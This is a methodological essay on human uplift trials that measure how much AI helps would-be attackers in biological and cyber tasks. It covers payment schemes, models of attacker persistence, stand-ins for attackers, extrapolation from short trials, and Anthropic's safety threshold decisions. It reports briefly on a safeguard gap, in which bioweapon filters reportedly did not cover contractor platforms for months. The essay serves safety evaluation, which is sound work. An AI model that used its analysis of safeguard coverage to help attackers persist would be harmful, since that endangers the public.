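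Participants may also work to satisfy the payment rule instead of pursuing the goal. Another study in the review paid $5 to anyone whose accuracy was above 65%. Participants who are comfortably above that threshold, or have no hope of reaching it, have little reason to try harder. Paying for one part of a task can also reduce effort on the rest. In a memory experiment that Camerer and Hogarth describe, people remembered 55% of the words worth five cents each and 18% of those worth one cent.

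Badly chosen milestones would make this worse. In Hong and colleagues' virus-production task, the milestone and full success depended on different measurements, so a large payment for the milestone might have led people to improve the first measurement without getting any closer to full success.

### A workable scheme and how to test it

A sensible scheme for a long trial combines hourly pay with small regular payments for attendance and larger payments for results. The example below uses invented amounts and success rates for a task that takes up to 156 hours over 39 sessions.

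| Payment | Amount | Average cost per person |
|---|---|---|
| Hourly pay | $25 an hour | $3,900 |
| Attendance | $10 a session | $390 |
| First milestone | $250, if half reach it | $125 |
| Whole task | $1,000, if 10% succeed | $100 |

The total of $4,515 assumes that everyone attends every session. Payments for results make up only about 5% of it, because most people don't earn the largest one. That is also why the milestone matters, since it gives people who doubt they can finish the whole task a goal they can reach.

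Both arms should get the same terms, and participants should learn them before they know which arm they are in. Weekly attendance payments are better than a single payment at the end, because people who have missed too many sessions to earn a final payment have no financial reason to stay. Hong and colleagues promised participants that they could withdraw and still be paid for the time they had worked. Any scheme should do the same, and attendance payments shouldn't be a large part of what people need to live on, so that they can afford to withdraw.

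Milestone payments conflict with the advice to keep milestones secret. Researchers can promise participants payment for confirmed progress without listing what counts, then pay them after the trial. Participants who were paid immediately would learn that they were on the right track, which is a form of help. However, a vague promise probably motivates people less than a specific one.

The most direct test of the scheme is to randomize the bonus within the AI and no-AI arms. Half of each arm could receive the results payments above, while the other half receives only hourly and attendance pay. Researchers would then compare the uplift with and without the bonus. If the bonus moved people from low to high effort in the table of invented figures, the trial would need about 1,000 participants for an 80% chance of detecting the change in uplift when AI rewards effort. It would need about 2,200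 when AI replaces effort.

Few long trials could afford that. A pilot could test the bonus in the control arm alone, using a single short stage of the task, and would need about 190 people to detect a rise in success from 10% to 25%. If the bonus clearly improved results, the researchers would know that low effort was lowering the control arm's success rate, but not how the bonus would affect the AI arm.

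The main trial can still include a smaller test of effort. Researchers could offer a random half of each arm a large bonus for the first stage and a small one for the second, and offer the other half the reverse. Everyone would then have the same total at stake, which matters because participants who talk to each other may resent unequal pay. Researchers can then check whether people work more actively, make more attempts or ask the AI system more questions when the larger bonus applies. Detecting a change in effort takes far fewer people than detecting a change in uplift, but these measures can't show by themselves that the extra effort was useful.

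The published results should include the hourly rate, the rules for each bonus and the number of people in each arm who earned it. McCaslin and colleagues ask developers to describe how they got people to perform well when a report compares an AI system with humans, and this information is just as important in an uplift trial. If a bonus has no effect, participants may have been trying hard already, or the bonus may have been too small. Either way, the result wouldn't show that they were trying as hard as someone who had chosen the goal.

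## Stakes and persistence

Even a well-paid participant who works hard throughout a trial differs from an attacker in ways that pay can't remove. The participant wants the result the researchers have agreed to pay for, and is finished once a sample passes the test. An attacker needs the result to serve their own purpose, and may decide halfway through that something easier would do.

A trial participant who fails might lose a bonus, but an attacker who fails might lose their savings or go to prison. Higher stakes can make people try harder, but they can also make people stop sooner or never start. An attacker who expects one failed intrusion to bring the police has only one attempt, so AI can help them only by improving that attempt.

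Secrecy limits whom an attacker can ask for help, so an AI system may be more useful to somebody who can't show a colleague what went wrong. Using one may also be risky, because its developer might notice the misuse, as Anthropic did in the GTG-1002 case. How isolated attackers are depends on the crime. *Cybercrime is (often) boring*, by Collier, Clayton and colleagues, describes public forums where people learn cybercrime skills and make friends. But even the people who run criminal services set limits. An operator who tolerates marijuana sales, for example, may refuse anything to do with bombs. Somebody planning a mass killing therefore probably has far fewer people to ask than somebody planning a fraud.

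Attackers also decide when to stop, while a trial ends on a date the researchers chose. A formula shows how much this difference can matter.

### The chance of giving up

Suppose an attacker succeeds on each attempt with chance p and, after each failure, gives up for good with chance q. Call the chance of eventual success S. The attacker succeeds straight away with chance p. With chance (1 − p)(1 − q), they fail but carry on, which puts them back where they started, with chance S of eventual success. So

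S = p + (1 − p)(1 − q)S,

and solving for S gives

S = p / (p + (1 − p)q).

In the table, AI doubles the chance of success on each attempt from 2% to 4%, and only persistence varies. The numbers are invented.

| Chance of quitting after a failure | Eventual success without AI | Eventual success with AI | Success ratio | Success difference |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100% (one attempt only) | 2.0% | 4.0% | 2.0 | 2.0 points |
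| 30% | 6.4% | 12.2% | 1.9 | 5.8 points |
| 10% | 16.9% | 29.4% | 1.7 | 12.5 points |
| 3% | 40.5% | 58.1% | 1.4 | 17.7 points |
| 1% | 67.1% | 80.6% | 1.2 | 13.5 points |
| 0.1% | 95.3% | 97.7% | 1.02 | 2.3 points |

The ratio of success rates with and without AI falls as people become more persistent, because more of them would have succeeded anyway. The difference between the two rates is larger for someone with a 1% chance of quitting than for someone with a 30% chance, so AI adds more successes among persistent people. But the difference peaks when the chance of quitting is around 3%, and AI hardly changes whether someone who almost never quits will succeed. AI still makes persistent people faster. At a 1% chance of quitting, it reduces the average number of attempts from 34 to 20, which saves about three months if each attempt takes a week.

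In a trial that pays by the hour, participants might each have time for eight attempts, with nobody quitting. About 15% of the control arm and 28% of the AI arm would succeed, a ratio of 1.9 and a difference of 13 points. The ratio happens to match the one for people with a 30% chance of quitting, while the difference is close to the one for people with a 1% chance, so at least one of the two figures would be wrong for any given attacker.

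AI could also make people less likely to quit, perhaps by suggesting what to try next, without changing their chance of success on each attempt. The formula implies that the odds of eventual success (the chance of success divided by the chance of failure) equal p/(1 − p) divided by q. Halving q therefore doubles the odds, and doubling a small p has almost exactly the same effect. If AI cut the chance of quitting from 30% to 15% and did nothing else, eventual success would rise from 6.4% to 12.0%. The eight-attempt trial would show 15% success in both arms, and so no uplift, because participants were already being paid enough that none of them quit.

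The formula assumes that people don't learn from failure and are all equally persistent. If some are more persistent than others, a few people can account for a large share of the successes. Suppose a tenth of would-be attackers have a 1% chance of quitting after each failure and the rest have a 30% chance. Without AI, the persistent tenth produces more than half of all successes. But about four fifths of the successes that AI adds come from the other nine tenths, because there are so many more of them.

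The formula also leaves out everything before the first attempt, and most people who could attack never make one. Transformer's *How worried should we be about AI biorisk?* quotes David Manheim, who founded a non-profit concerned with long-term risks, on why terrorism is so rare: most people don't want to do it, and "They're busy." The few who do want to rarely have the expertise. In the same article, Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, worries that AI could supply it to "malicious (but otherwise average) people". A trial of paid novices can't show whether such people would persist long enough to use it.

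### Where the 1% comes from

*Measuring skill-based uplift from AI in a real biological laboratory* uses 1% as an unmeasured example of how a highly dedicated attacker might behave. The figure is the chance that the attacker stops using the AI system after a failure, though the attacker could still pursue the goal by other means.

That trial's results are weak evidence about persistence. Six of its ten participants failed at the first attempt, and all six tried again. Even if each had a 30% chance of quitting, there would be about a 12% chance that none would quit. The participants were also employees who knew from the start that they had two attempts. Aum Shinrikyo abandoned biological weapons after at least nine failed attacks, which would suggest about an 11% or lower chance of quitting after each failure, but less persistent groups are missing from the record.

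The best evidence that AI can change persistence comes from short mathematics tests. In *AI Assistance Reduces Persistence and Hurts Independent Performance*, Liu, Christian and colleagues (2026) paid people a flat fee to solve fraction problems and let them skip any problem without penalty. Some participants had a chatbot until the researchers removed it without warning before the last three problems. While they had it, they skipped fewer problems than the control group. After losing it, they skipped 20% of the remaining problems in the first experiment, compared with 11% in the control group.

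Part of that gap may come from who stayed in the analysis. The researchers excluded people who solved fewer than three of the first 12 problems, but people with the chatbot could reach three by copying its answers. This removed 43 of 163 people from the control group but only six of 191 from the AI group, so the AI group probably kept more people who struggled with fractions. A second experiment fixed this by testing everybody beforehand. The skip rates were then 10% and 7%, a difference that could easily be due to chance.

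Neither result applies directly to an attacker. The chatbot already had the solutions, so participants could ask for the answer and rarely had to decide whether to try again after failing. The drop in persistence after they lost the chatbot is more suggestive. An attacker who relied on an AI system and then lost the account might quit sooner than one who had never used it, and a trial with uninterrupted access would miss this effect.

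How people used the chatbot may matter too. In Liu and colleagues' second experiment, participants who mostly asked for answers later skipped 13% of problems, compared with 5% for those who asked for hints. But participants chose how to use the chatbot, and people who prefer hints may be more persistent to begin with.

### The tireless attacker

Descriptions of attackers often make them sound brilliant and relentless. Collier and Clayton (2022), in *A “sophisticated attack”?*, observe that almost every cybercrime, however ordinary, is reported as a sophisticated attack, and they blame the incentives of those who report it. A company that has lost its customers' data presumably looks less careless if its attacker seems formidable. A study designer who relies on such reports may overestimate how persistent real attackers are.

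Collier and colleagues found a good deal of boredom in cybercrime work. They carried out eleven interviews with people who ran "booter" services, which knock websites or rival gamers offline for a fee, and read posts from cybercrime forums. Most of the work was maintenance and customer support. Servers failed, hosting companies threw the operators out, and customers complained. The routine attracted some people at first, because they could do it while playing video games, but it wore them down. One operator left after almost a year, having "lost all motivation". Another person wrote about a network of hijacked computers, "got bored n deleted it".

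The interviewees sell services to other criminals, and they may tell us little about spies or terrorists. Collier and colleagues expect burnout where strong political or cultural motives are absent, but note that some motives for cybercrime persist regardless of failure, cost or risk. Boredom with a working business also doesn't show how someone would respond to repeated failure, and almost a year is still much longer than any uplift trial has lasted. So the interviews are a reason to doubt a 1% chance of quitting for ordinary criminals, but they don't make an eight-hour trial any more realistic.

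AI might also prolong campaigns by taking over the chores that make people quit, even if it never helps them break into anything. The operators hadn't automated these chores, largely because they lacked the skill. *Stand-Alone Complex or Vibercrime?* (Hughes, Collier and Thomas, 2026) finds that the most disruptive uses of AI in the cybercrime underground are in logistics and automation, such as running fake accounts and writing the first message of a scam. A trial would need to include the chores to detect this effect, and most designers would leave them out as a waste of participants' time.

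### Less need for AI, or better use of it?

Trials may overstate the uplift AI gives real attackers if AI replaces effort, because determined people would manage without it. But if AI rewards effort, trials may understate the uplift, because determined people would get more out of it.

The formula shows when the first view holds. If the chance of success on each attempt is well above the chance of quitting, most people succeed eventually and AI can add little. If it is well below, most people quit before they succeed, even if they are persistent. On a harder task, with a 0.1% chance of success on each attempt and a 1% chance of quitting after a failure, only 9% of people would ever succeed without AI. Doubling the chance of success on each attempt would raise this to 17%, a ratio of 1.8, compared with 1.2 for the same dedicated people on the easier task. Whether determined people would manage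 anyway therefore depends on the task as much as on the people.

The second view also requires that determination make AI itself more effective. If AI quadrupled determined people's chance on the harder task, where it doubled paid participants' chance, 29% of determined people would eventually succeed with AI. On the easier task, quadrupling the chance would raise eventual success from 67% to 90%, a ratio of only 1.3. So even if determined people use AI much better, a paid trial can still overstate the ratio for them when the task is easy enough.

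Evidence from real offenders gives each view some support. Hughes and colleagues collected nearly 98,000 forum threads mentioning AI from November 2022 to December 2025, and read more than 3,200 closely. Unskilled people found AI coding tools of little use compared with the ready-made scripts already in circulation. Newcomers also valued the company of other hackers as much as the knowledge they gained. This fits the first view, since people who wanted to commit cybercrime already had other help. But the gains from AI went largely to people who were already skilled, which fits the second view if skill is a sign of past determination. This pattern may only show, however, that AI is easier to use for people who know the subject.

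Forum posts record only what people choose to discuss, and a group with a working method has reasons to keep quiet about it. The study also leaves out governments and serious organized crime. Most of the threads the researchers read closely predate the AI agents that Sperisen and colleagues tested, although the researchers later added a smaller sample running to July 2026. The finding about unskilled people may not hold at all for biological weapons, which have no comparable market in ready-made scripts.

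Researchers could test the two views by measuring persistence before assigning participants to arms. They might give everyone a dull, unpaid puzzle that they can drop at any time, and record how long each person continues. If determined people manage without AI, the persistent half of the control arm should do much better than the other half, and AI should narrow that gap. If determined people get more out of AI, the gap should be wider in the AI arm. Comparing uplift between the two halves would take several times as many participants as measuring overall uplift. Persistence with a puzzle is also only a rough guide to persistence with a personally important goal.

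It is easier to measure whether AI changes the chance of quitting. When the paid sessions end, researchers could keep the laboratory or practice network open and let unsuccessful participants come back without pay. If 70% of them returned in the control arm and 85% in the AI arm, about 240 unsuccessful participants would give an 80% chance of detecting the difference. A task so hard that almost everyone fails would ruin the main comparison through a floor effect, but it would make this one easier because more participants would be eligible to return. The result would show how AI affects persistence in unpaid volunteers, who are closer to attackers, at least in that respect, than people paid by the hour.

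### Stand-ins for attackers

Since researchers can't recruit attackers, they look for people who resemble them in some useful way.

Role-play, as in the exercise by Mouton and colleagues, is the cheapest option. It can help researchers learn which routes people would consider and what they would ask an AI system, but it is a poor way to study persistence because pretending to want something doesn't motivate people to work through the night for it. Some researchers offer money to make a role feel more real. Kaur and colleagues found that 36 of the 97 studies they examined on decisions made with AI used incentives for a stated purpose, mostly to make the experiment more realistic. One study described its bonus as a way to "simulate stakes". A bonus gives people something to gain but no reason to hide what they are doing.

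*The Tularosa Study*, by Ferguson-Walter, Shade and colleagues, describes an experiment on how decoy computers affect attackers. The participants were 132 professional penetration testers, skilled workers whom companies pay to break into their networks and report the weaknesses. (*Examining the Efficacy of Decoy-based and Psychological Cyber Deception*, by Ferguson-Walter, Major and colleagues, gives the number as 138.) The researchers considered testers the closest available group to malicious attackers. Each tester worked alone for two days, spending one day on each of two versions of a 50-machine practice network.

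The testers normally worked in groups of two or three on jobs that lasted one to two weeks. The researchers acknowledge that they limited testing to one day per network because of cost, and that real attackers often decide how long to continue based on their interest, the difficulty and their other priorities. The researchers don't know whether the results apply to other kinds of attackers. On questionnaires, the testers reported enjoying hard problems more than a comparison group did, which may make them persistent. They also scored higher on agreeableness, which includes a tendency to trust and comply with others and seems unlikely to be typical of criminals.

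Testers would suit a trial about skilled intruders, especially if researchers let them work in their usual teams for their usual two weeks, but they can't represent beginners. McCaslin and colleagues raise the same problem with AI companies' own staff, who may be more technically sophisticated than many attackers, and with security clearance holders, who may know far more about the subject.

Competitions with prizes attract willing participants who will work through the night to win. Many hacking contests use a format called capture the flag, in which contestants look for hidden pieces of text, called flags, that prove they have broken in. *The World (of CTF) is Not Enough Data*, which draws lessons from the Tularosa experiment, argues that such contests aren't sufficient for measuring human performance or psychology. The Tularosa researchers left flags out of their own experiment, partly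 because they worried that flags would motivate participants in the wrong way. Without flags, some testers couldn't clearly tell when they had finished.

That confusion was probably realistic. Contestants have a strong reason to keep going after a failure, because they know that every challenge has a solution and they recognize it on sight. An attacker may be looking for a weakness that isn't there. Contestants are therefore likely to persist longer than they would against a real target, although a designer could correct for this by including some impossible challenges and telling contestants so in advance. Contests are more useful for measuring what highly motivated people can do with AI at their best, as long as organizers assign the AI system at random instead of letting teams choose.

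Hobbyists working on harmless projects of their own probably come closest to an attacker's persistence. Somebody who restores old computers, or grows orchids from seed in sterile jars, has chosen the goal, pays for the materials and can give up at any time. Researchers could log every attempt over a year and see how often people quit after a failure, with and without AI. Because the projects would differ, each person would need to write down what counts as success before learning which arm they were in.

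Researchers would struggle to keep a control group from using AI, because few hobbyists would give it up for a year and researchers can't monitor them at home. They could instead offer a random half of the hobbyists training and free access to a better AI system, and let the rest work as they like. If the offer raised the share of people using AI from 30% to 80%, the difference between the groups would be about half the effect of using AI, and the trial would need about four times as many participants as one in which everyone kept to their assigned group. Hobbyists choose their own goals and can stop when they like, as attackers can, but they can also ask their clubs for advice and lose little when they fail, so this design doesn't reproduce the secrecy or danger of an attack.

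### How far researchers may raise the stakes

*Measuring skill-based uplift from AI in a real biological laboratory* says that paying participants could imitate a malicious actor's motivation, but that the amount shouldn't be coercive or make them feel indebted to the researchers. Participants who feel they owe the researchers a success may behave differently from people who want to succeed.

Within that limit, researchers can make failed attempts cost participants money. They could give each participant $300 at the start, charge $20 per attempt and let people keep whatever is left when they stop. Participants would then have to decide whether another attempt was worth $20, without risking their own money. Researchers would need to choose the prize for success carefully. If an attempt has a 2% chance of success, paying $20 for it is worthwhile, on average, only if the prize is above $1,000.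 At a 4% chance, that threshold falls to $500. If AI raised the chance from 2% to 4%, a $750 prize would make continuing worthwhile only for people with AI, so researchers would need to try more than one amount before treating the difference in persistence as an effect of AI.

Researchers can only partly reproduce an attacker's stakes. They can't put participants' savings or liberty at risk, and falsely convincing people that they face arrest would be cruel. Participants must also be free to withdraw, while an attacker who has already committed a crime can't simply walk away. Researchers can't recruit people who have an attacker's motives either, because a trial that worked would leave those people better able to carry out an attack.

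## Applying a trial's result to a longer campaign

People who decide whether to release an AI system usually have to rely on trials much shorter than the campaigns they worry about. Suppose a developer reports that 30% of the AI arm and 20% of the control arm finished a task within 160 working hours, and concludes that the system raises an attacker's chance of success by half. That conclusion could be roughly right or badly wrong for an attacker who would work for 1,000 hours. A reader can't calculate the 1,000-hour result from these two percentages, but can work out which results are still possible.

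### From two percentages to a range

Readers can use the time limit and the number of participants who had not finished to judge how much a longer trial might have changed the result. Here, 80% of the control arm and 70% of the AI arm had not finished, so most of what would happen by 1,000 hours is unknown. If 95% of both arms had finished, more time could hardly have changed the result. The number of unfinished participants who were still working also matters, because some of them might have finished the next day, which is much less likely for people who had given up.

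A success curve shows whether each arm was still gaining successes when the trial stopped. Without one, every row of this table fits the developer's percentages:

| Assumption about the task | Control arm at 1,000 hours | AI arm at 1,000 hours | Success ratio | Success difference |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One step, with steady progress in both arms | 75% | 89% | 1.2 | 14 points |
| Three equal steps in sequence | 99.6% | Over 99.9% | 1.0 | 0.3 points |
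| Nobody else in either arm will ever succeed | 20% | 30% | 1.5 | 10 points |
| The control arm is stuck, but the AI arm progresses steadily | 20% | 89% | 4.5 | 69 points |

The first two rows use the one-step and three-step formulas from the section on time limits. The developer's conclusion holds only in the third row, where more time makes no difference to anyone.

If a curve of successes over time shows that the control arm was still succeeding at a steady rate in the last few weeks, the arm wasn't stuck, and the last two rows are unlikely. If successes were rare at first and then became frequent, the three-step row is more likely. Without a curve, a reader can still look at why some participants didn't finish. Running out of time suggests the first two rows, while repeating the same mistake suggests the last two.

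The table also treats 20% and 30% as exact. With 100 people in each arm, the 95% confidence interval for the ratio at 160 hours is about 0.9 to 2.5, so the full range at 1,000 hours is wider than the table shows.

Even a range this wide can be enough to make a decision. A developer who would add safeguards for a 10-point difference doesn't need to know whether the true difference is 14 or 69 points, and only has to worry about the second row. The range also depends on how long the attacker would keep trying. For someone who would quit after 80 hours, the 80-hour point on the curve is a better guide than the final result, provided the trial's deadline didn't affect how participants paced themselves.

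### Reading a success curve

Most published success curves are Kaplan–Meier curves, which account for people who leave before the trial ends. Suppose ten people start an eight-week trial in the control arm. One succeeds in week 2, two leave in week 3, one succeeds in week 4, two leave in week 5 and one succeeds in week 7. The other three are still working at the end.

To draw the curve, a researcher calculates, for each week with a success, the share of people working that week who did not succeed. Multiplying these shares gives the estimated share of the arm that has not yet succeeded, and the rest of the arm counts as successes.

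| Week | People working | Share who did not succeed | Estimated share unfinished | Success curve |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 10 | 9/10 | 90% | 10% |
| 4 | 7 | 6/7 | 77% | 23% |
| 7 | 4 | 3/4 | 58% | 42% |

Only three of the ten people succeeded, but the curve ends at 42% because the method assumes that the four who left would have done as well as those who stayed. This adds the equivalent of 1.2 successes.

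That assumption is reasonable if people leave because they move house or find another job, but it fails if they leave because they are discouraged. Suppose nobody leaves the AI arm, and four of its ten people succeed, in weeks 2, 3, 4 and 7. Its curve ends at 40%, slightly below the control arm's 42%. But if the four control participants left because they were hopelessly stuck, the control arm's true figure is 30%, and AI helped. The control arm's curve would hide that benefit because it is calculated as though the people who gave up had kept working.

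A reader should therefore check when and why people left each arm. In Hong and colleagues' trial, attendance was high and similar in both arms, so dropout may have raised both curves a little but probably didn't change the gap between them much.

The restricted mean time to success summarizes a curve in one number. It is the average time people took, counting anyone who hadn't succeeded by the time limit as having taken the full time. In the AI arm above, four people took 2, 3, 4 and 7 weeks and the other six count as 8 weeks each, so the average is 6.4 weeks. The control arm's average is 6.7 weeks using its Kaplan–Meier curve, or 6.9 weeks assuming the people who left would never have succeeded.

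A restricted mean can be interpreted only alongside its time limit. In Hong and colleagues' control arm, far more people succeeded at cell culture than at measuring RNA, yet the restricted mean was 39.3 days for cell culture and 22.9 days for RNA. The RNA mean was lower because the researchers released that task late, so nobody's time could exceed about 23 days.

The warm-up task in that trial shows why readers need more than one summary of the results. The final success rates were nearly the same, but the median time to success was 2.0 days with AI and 3.1 days without, and the median number of attempts was five with AI and eight without. A one-sided test comparing the whole curves gave a P value of 0.016. The restricted mean times to success were 11.3 days with AI and 14.5 days without, a difference that could easily be due to chance, probably because the people who never succeeded count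 as 53 days each and outweigh a gap of about one day. AI therefore seems to have helped people finish sooner a task that most of them would have completed anyway.

### Models of how far people got

When few people finish, researchers can compare how far everyone got. Hong and colleagues divided each task into steps and fitted a proportional-odds model, which assumes that AI multiplies the odds of getting past every step by the same number. Suppose that number is 2:

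| Progress | Control arm | AI arm | Success ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Completed at least one step | 50% | 67% | 1.3 |
| Completed at least two steps | 20% | 33% | 1.7 |
| Completed all three steps | 5% | 9.5% | 1.9 |

With 100 people in each arm, a difference between 5% and 9.5% could easily be due to chance, while one between 50% and 67% probably isn't. The model uses the clear result at the first step to help estimate the effect at the last, which is useful if AI helps about equally at every step. If AI helps people start but not finish, the model will overstate the uplift in completed tasks.

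There are signs of this in the cloning task, where the AI arm was ahead at every step except the last. People with AI also made their first request for materials sooner, but that is progress only if they request the right materials, and the two arms did so at similar rates.

The result also depends on how researchers define the steps. When Rodriguez and colleagues recounted the AI arm, the number of people who passed the fragment step fell from 56 to 33. Without the same recount for the control arm, it isn't clear whether the model's estimate for cloning should go up or down.

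### Multiplying the uplift at each stage

Multiplying the uplift at each stage of a campaign can overestimate the uplift for the whole campaign. Hong and colleagues estimate that AI makes success at a typical laboratory task of this kind 1.42 times as likely. Multiplying that ratio across three such tasks gives about 2.9, but the same statistical model gives a ratio of only 1.32 for completing all three core tasks.

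The two figures aren't strictly comparable. The 1.42 is a prediction for new people attempting a hypothetical new task, based on all five tasks in the trial. The 1.32 is for three particular tasks, including cloning, where the AI arm did slightly worse. Both are also very uncertain. The 95% credible interval, which has a 95% chance of containing the true value according to the model, is 0.74 to 2.62 for the typical task and 0.69 to 2.35 for the three-task sequence. Cubing the ends of the first interval gives a range of 0.4 to 18, which is too wide to be useful.

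A fairer test compares the product of the observed ratios for the three core tasks with the observed ratio for completing all three. The ratios were 1.25 for cell culture, 0.85 for cloning and 1.54 for virus production, giving a product of 1.62, while the ratio for completing all three was 0.79. This difference doesn't refute multiplication either, because only nine people completed all three tasks, and one or two more successes in the AI arm would have changed the ratio a great deal. The mathematical reasons for doubting multiplication are stronger.

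Multiplying success rates across stages can mislead because skill carries over from one stage to the next. Suppose 10% of people succeed at each of three stages without AI and 14.2% succeed with it. If success at each stage were independent of the others, 0.1% would complete all three without AI and 0.29% with it, a ratio of 2.86. But if the same people succeed at every stage, 10% complete all three without AI and 14.2% with it, so the ratio is still 1.42. Multiplying would then overstate the ratio, and it would understate the number of people who succeed with AI about fiftyfold.

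Even the modest overlap in skill that Hong and colleagues assumed when they planned the trial lowered the expected ratio from 2.4 to 2.15.

Repeated attempts also reduce the combined ratio from multiplying stages. Suppose AI raises the chance of success on one attempt from 20% to 28.4%, again a ratio of 1.42. After eight independent attempts, 83% of people would have succeeded at least once without AI and 93% with it, a ratio of 1.12. Across three independent stages, the combined ratio would then be 1.4 instead of 2.9. Stage ratios from a trial that allows only one attempt, or a short time, will therefore exaggerate the ratio for an attacker who can keep trying.

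Multiplying the ratios for each stage works when success at one stage is unrelated to success at the others and each person gets one attempt at each. The product is too low if different people succeed at each stage without AI but the same people succeed at every stage with it. Readers can't tell from separate stage results which case applies, so the number of people who completed the whole sequence is valuable even when it is small.

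### When eight weeks show no difference

In Hong and colleagues' main result, the success rate was 5.2% with AI and 6.6% without it. This doesn't establish that AI gave no help, because the trial would probably have missed a doubling of the odds of success. Even if AI had tripled the odds, the trial would have missed the effect about one time in four.

The eight-week trial did provide evidence against very large effects. The statistical model's upper limit of 2.62 for a typical task suggests that AI didn't make success three or four times as likely for these beginners. But that limit applies only to the trial's conditions, and Hong and colleagues caution against using their results to estimate the worst case.

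The AI group's faster cell culture and extra steps don't prove that AI would eventually have produced more successes. If AI only sped people up, the final success rates would have converged. The trial suggests that large uplift within eight weeks is unlikely and modest uplift is plausible, but it can't establish what would happen over a year.

### From a two-day trial to a safety threshold

Anthropic's *Risk Report* (February 2026) lists an uplift of 2.53 for Claude Opus 4 in the two-day planning trial, below the threshold of 2.8 for the stricter safeguards that Anthropic calls ASL-3. Readers could easily mistake this for a finding that the model makes a biological attack about two and a half times as likely to succeed.

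However, the figure is a ratio of rubric scores. Plans by participants with the model scored 63%, plus or minus 13 points, and the control group's plans scored 25%. These scores aren't probabilities of success, because one missing step can make a plan fail. Anthropic notes that all participants made critical failures. If success requires a plan with no critical failures, neither group succeeded, so a ratio of success rates can't be calculated.

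Opus 4's ratio of 2.53 is below the threshold of 2.8, but the threshold is within its margin of error. If the control score of 25% is exact, a score between 50% and 76% for Opus 4 gives a ratio between 2.0 and 3.0. The weaker Claude Sonnet 4 scored 42%, give or take 11 points, so its ratio was between 1.2 and 2.1, entirely below the threshold. This fits Anthropic's decision to give Opus 4 the stricter safeguards, a decision it calls precautionary.

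A threshold set as a ratio to the control group's score depends on the trial's time limit. Nobody can score above 100%, so with a control score of 25% the highest possible ratio is 4. If the control group had two weeks and reached 40%, the highest possible ratio would be 2.5, and no AI system could reach the threshold, however dangerous it was. A developer who lengthened the trial would have to set a new threshold.

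Anthropic doesn't adjust the 2.53 figure for time. It acknowledges that it is hard to estimate from such results how much the model would help with a complex project lasting months. It attributes this to uncertainty about who the attackers are, disagreement about how much hands-on skill matters, and the need to test harmless substitutes, but it doesn't list the two-day limit as a reason.

When judging its safeguards, Anthropic expects a non-expert to need dozens of answers over weeks or months. It therefore worries most about bypasses that work reliably across many questions, and less about those that work only briefly. This is sensible, but in the same document Anthropic judges the model using a two-day trial result that it has not adjusted for a longer campaign.

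The safeguards also have to work for as long as the campaign would last. According to The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off*, Anthropic disclosed in its next risk report, from August 2026, that the filters had not covered its human-feedback platforms for eleven months. Roughly 50,000 people had this unfiltered access. Eleven months is longer than Anthropic thinks an attacker would need, though this isn't evidence that anyone misused the access.

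The missing adjustment matters most for weaker models, because Anthropic reserves these trials for models below the frontier, to decide whether they need the stricter safeguards. It didn't repeat the trial for Claude Opus 4.6, which already had them. Overstating long-term uplift from a two-day trial would lead to unnecessary safeguards, and understating it could leave a model with too few. Sonnet 4's result of 1.70 would be reassuring if more time mainly helped the control group catch up, but much less so if people with AI would have kept improving. Anthropic also relied on other tests, including three days of questioning by specialists, so the decision didn't depend on this trial alone.

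Decisions about expert attackers may be based on tests of even fewer people. According to MCNAIR's *Review of the CB risk determination in the Claude Mythos 5.1*, the human-run evaluations behind a later Anthropic decision may have involved fewer than ten experts. Even if nine experts had each attempted a whole project with the model and failed, the true success rate could still be as high as 28% at 95% confidence.

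### What a report needs to state

No established reporting standard covers all of this. The first version of STREAM, a standard by McCaslin and colleagues, applies to benchmarks, which are sets of test questions for the AI system itself. For developers who compare the system's score with people's, STREAM's template includes questions about how long those people had, what tools they could use and how the developer motivated them. An appendix gives preliminary advice on uplift trials, including a warning that effects over days may be very different from effects over weeks or months. The appendix also refers to medical standards, including CONSORT for reporting trials and ICH E9 for statistical questions such as missing data. *Principles and Guidelines for Randomized Controlled Trials in AI Evaluation* recommends stating which people, tasks, settings and AI systems a result is meant to cover.

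To apply a result to a longer campaign, a reader needs these facts about time and effort:

- the time limit in working hours and the calendar time it covered
- the hours people in each arm actually worked, including AI training and any known study outside the sessions
- the number of people in each arm who succeeded, left, gave up without leaving, and were still working at the end
- a success curve for each arm, with the number still working at several points
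- how the analysis counted people who left, and the result under the opposite assumption
- the number of attempts people could make and did make
- the number who reached each milestone, and whether the researchers defined the milestones before seeing the results
- hourly pay, the rules for each bonus and the number of people in each arm who earned one
- the AI systems people used and the dates of any changes
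- the stages that participants completed themselves, the stages that researchers completed for them, and the number of people who completed the whole sequence
- the length, staffing and starting skill of the campaign that the trial represents, with a range for the uplift over that campaign
- any threshold for action, the date when the developer set it and the time limit it assumes

Anthropic gives the two-day limit, the scores and the threshold for its planning trial, but its summary omits the number of participants. McCaslin and colleagues allow developers to withhold details that could help an attacker. That exception will rarely apply to the facts in this list because, for example, reporting how many people were still working in week eight doesn't reveal what they were doing.
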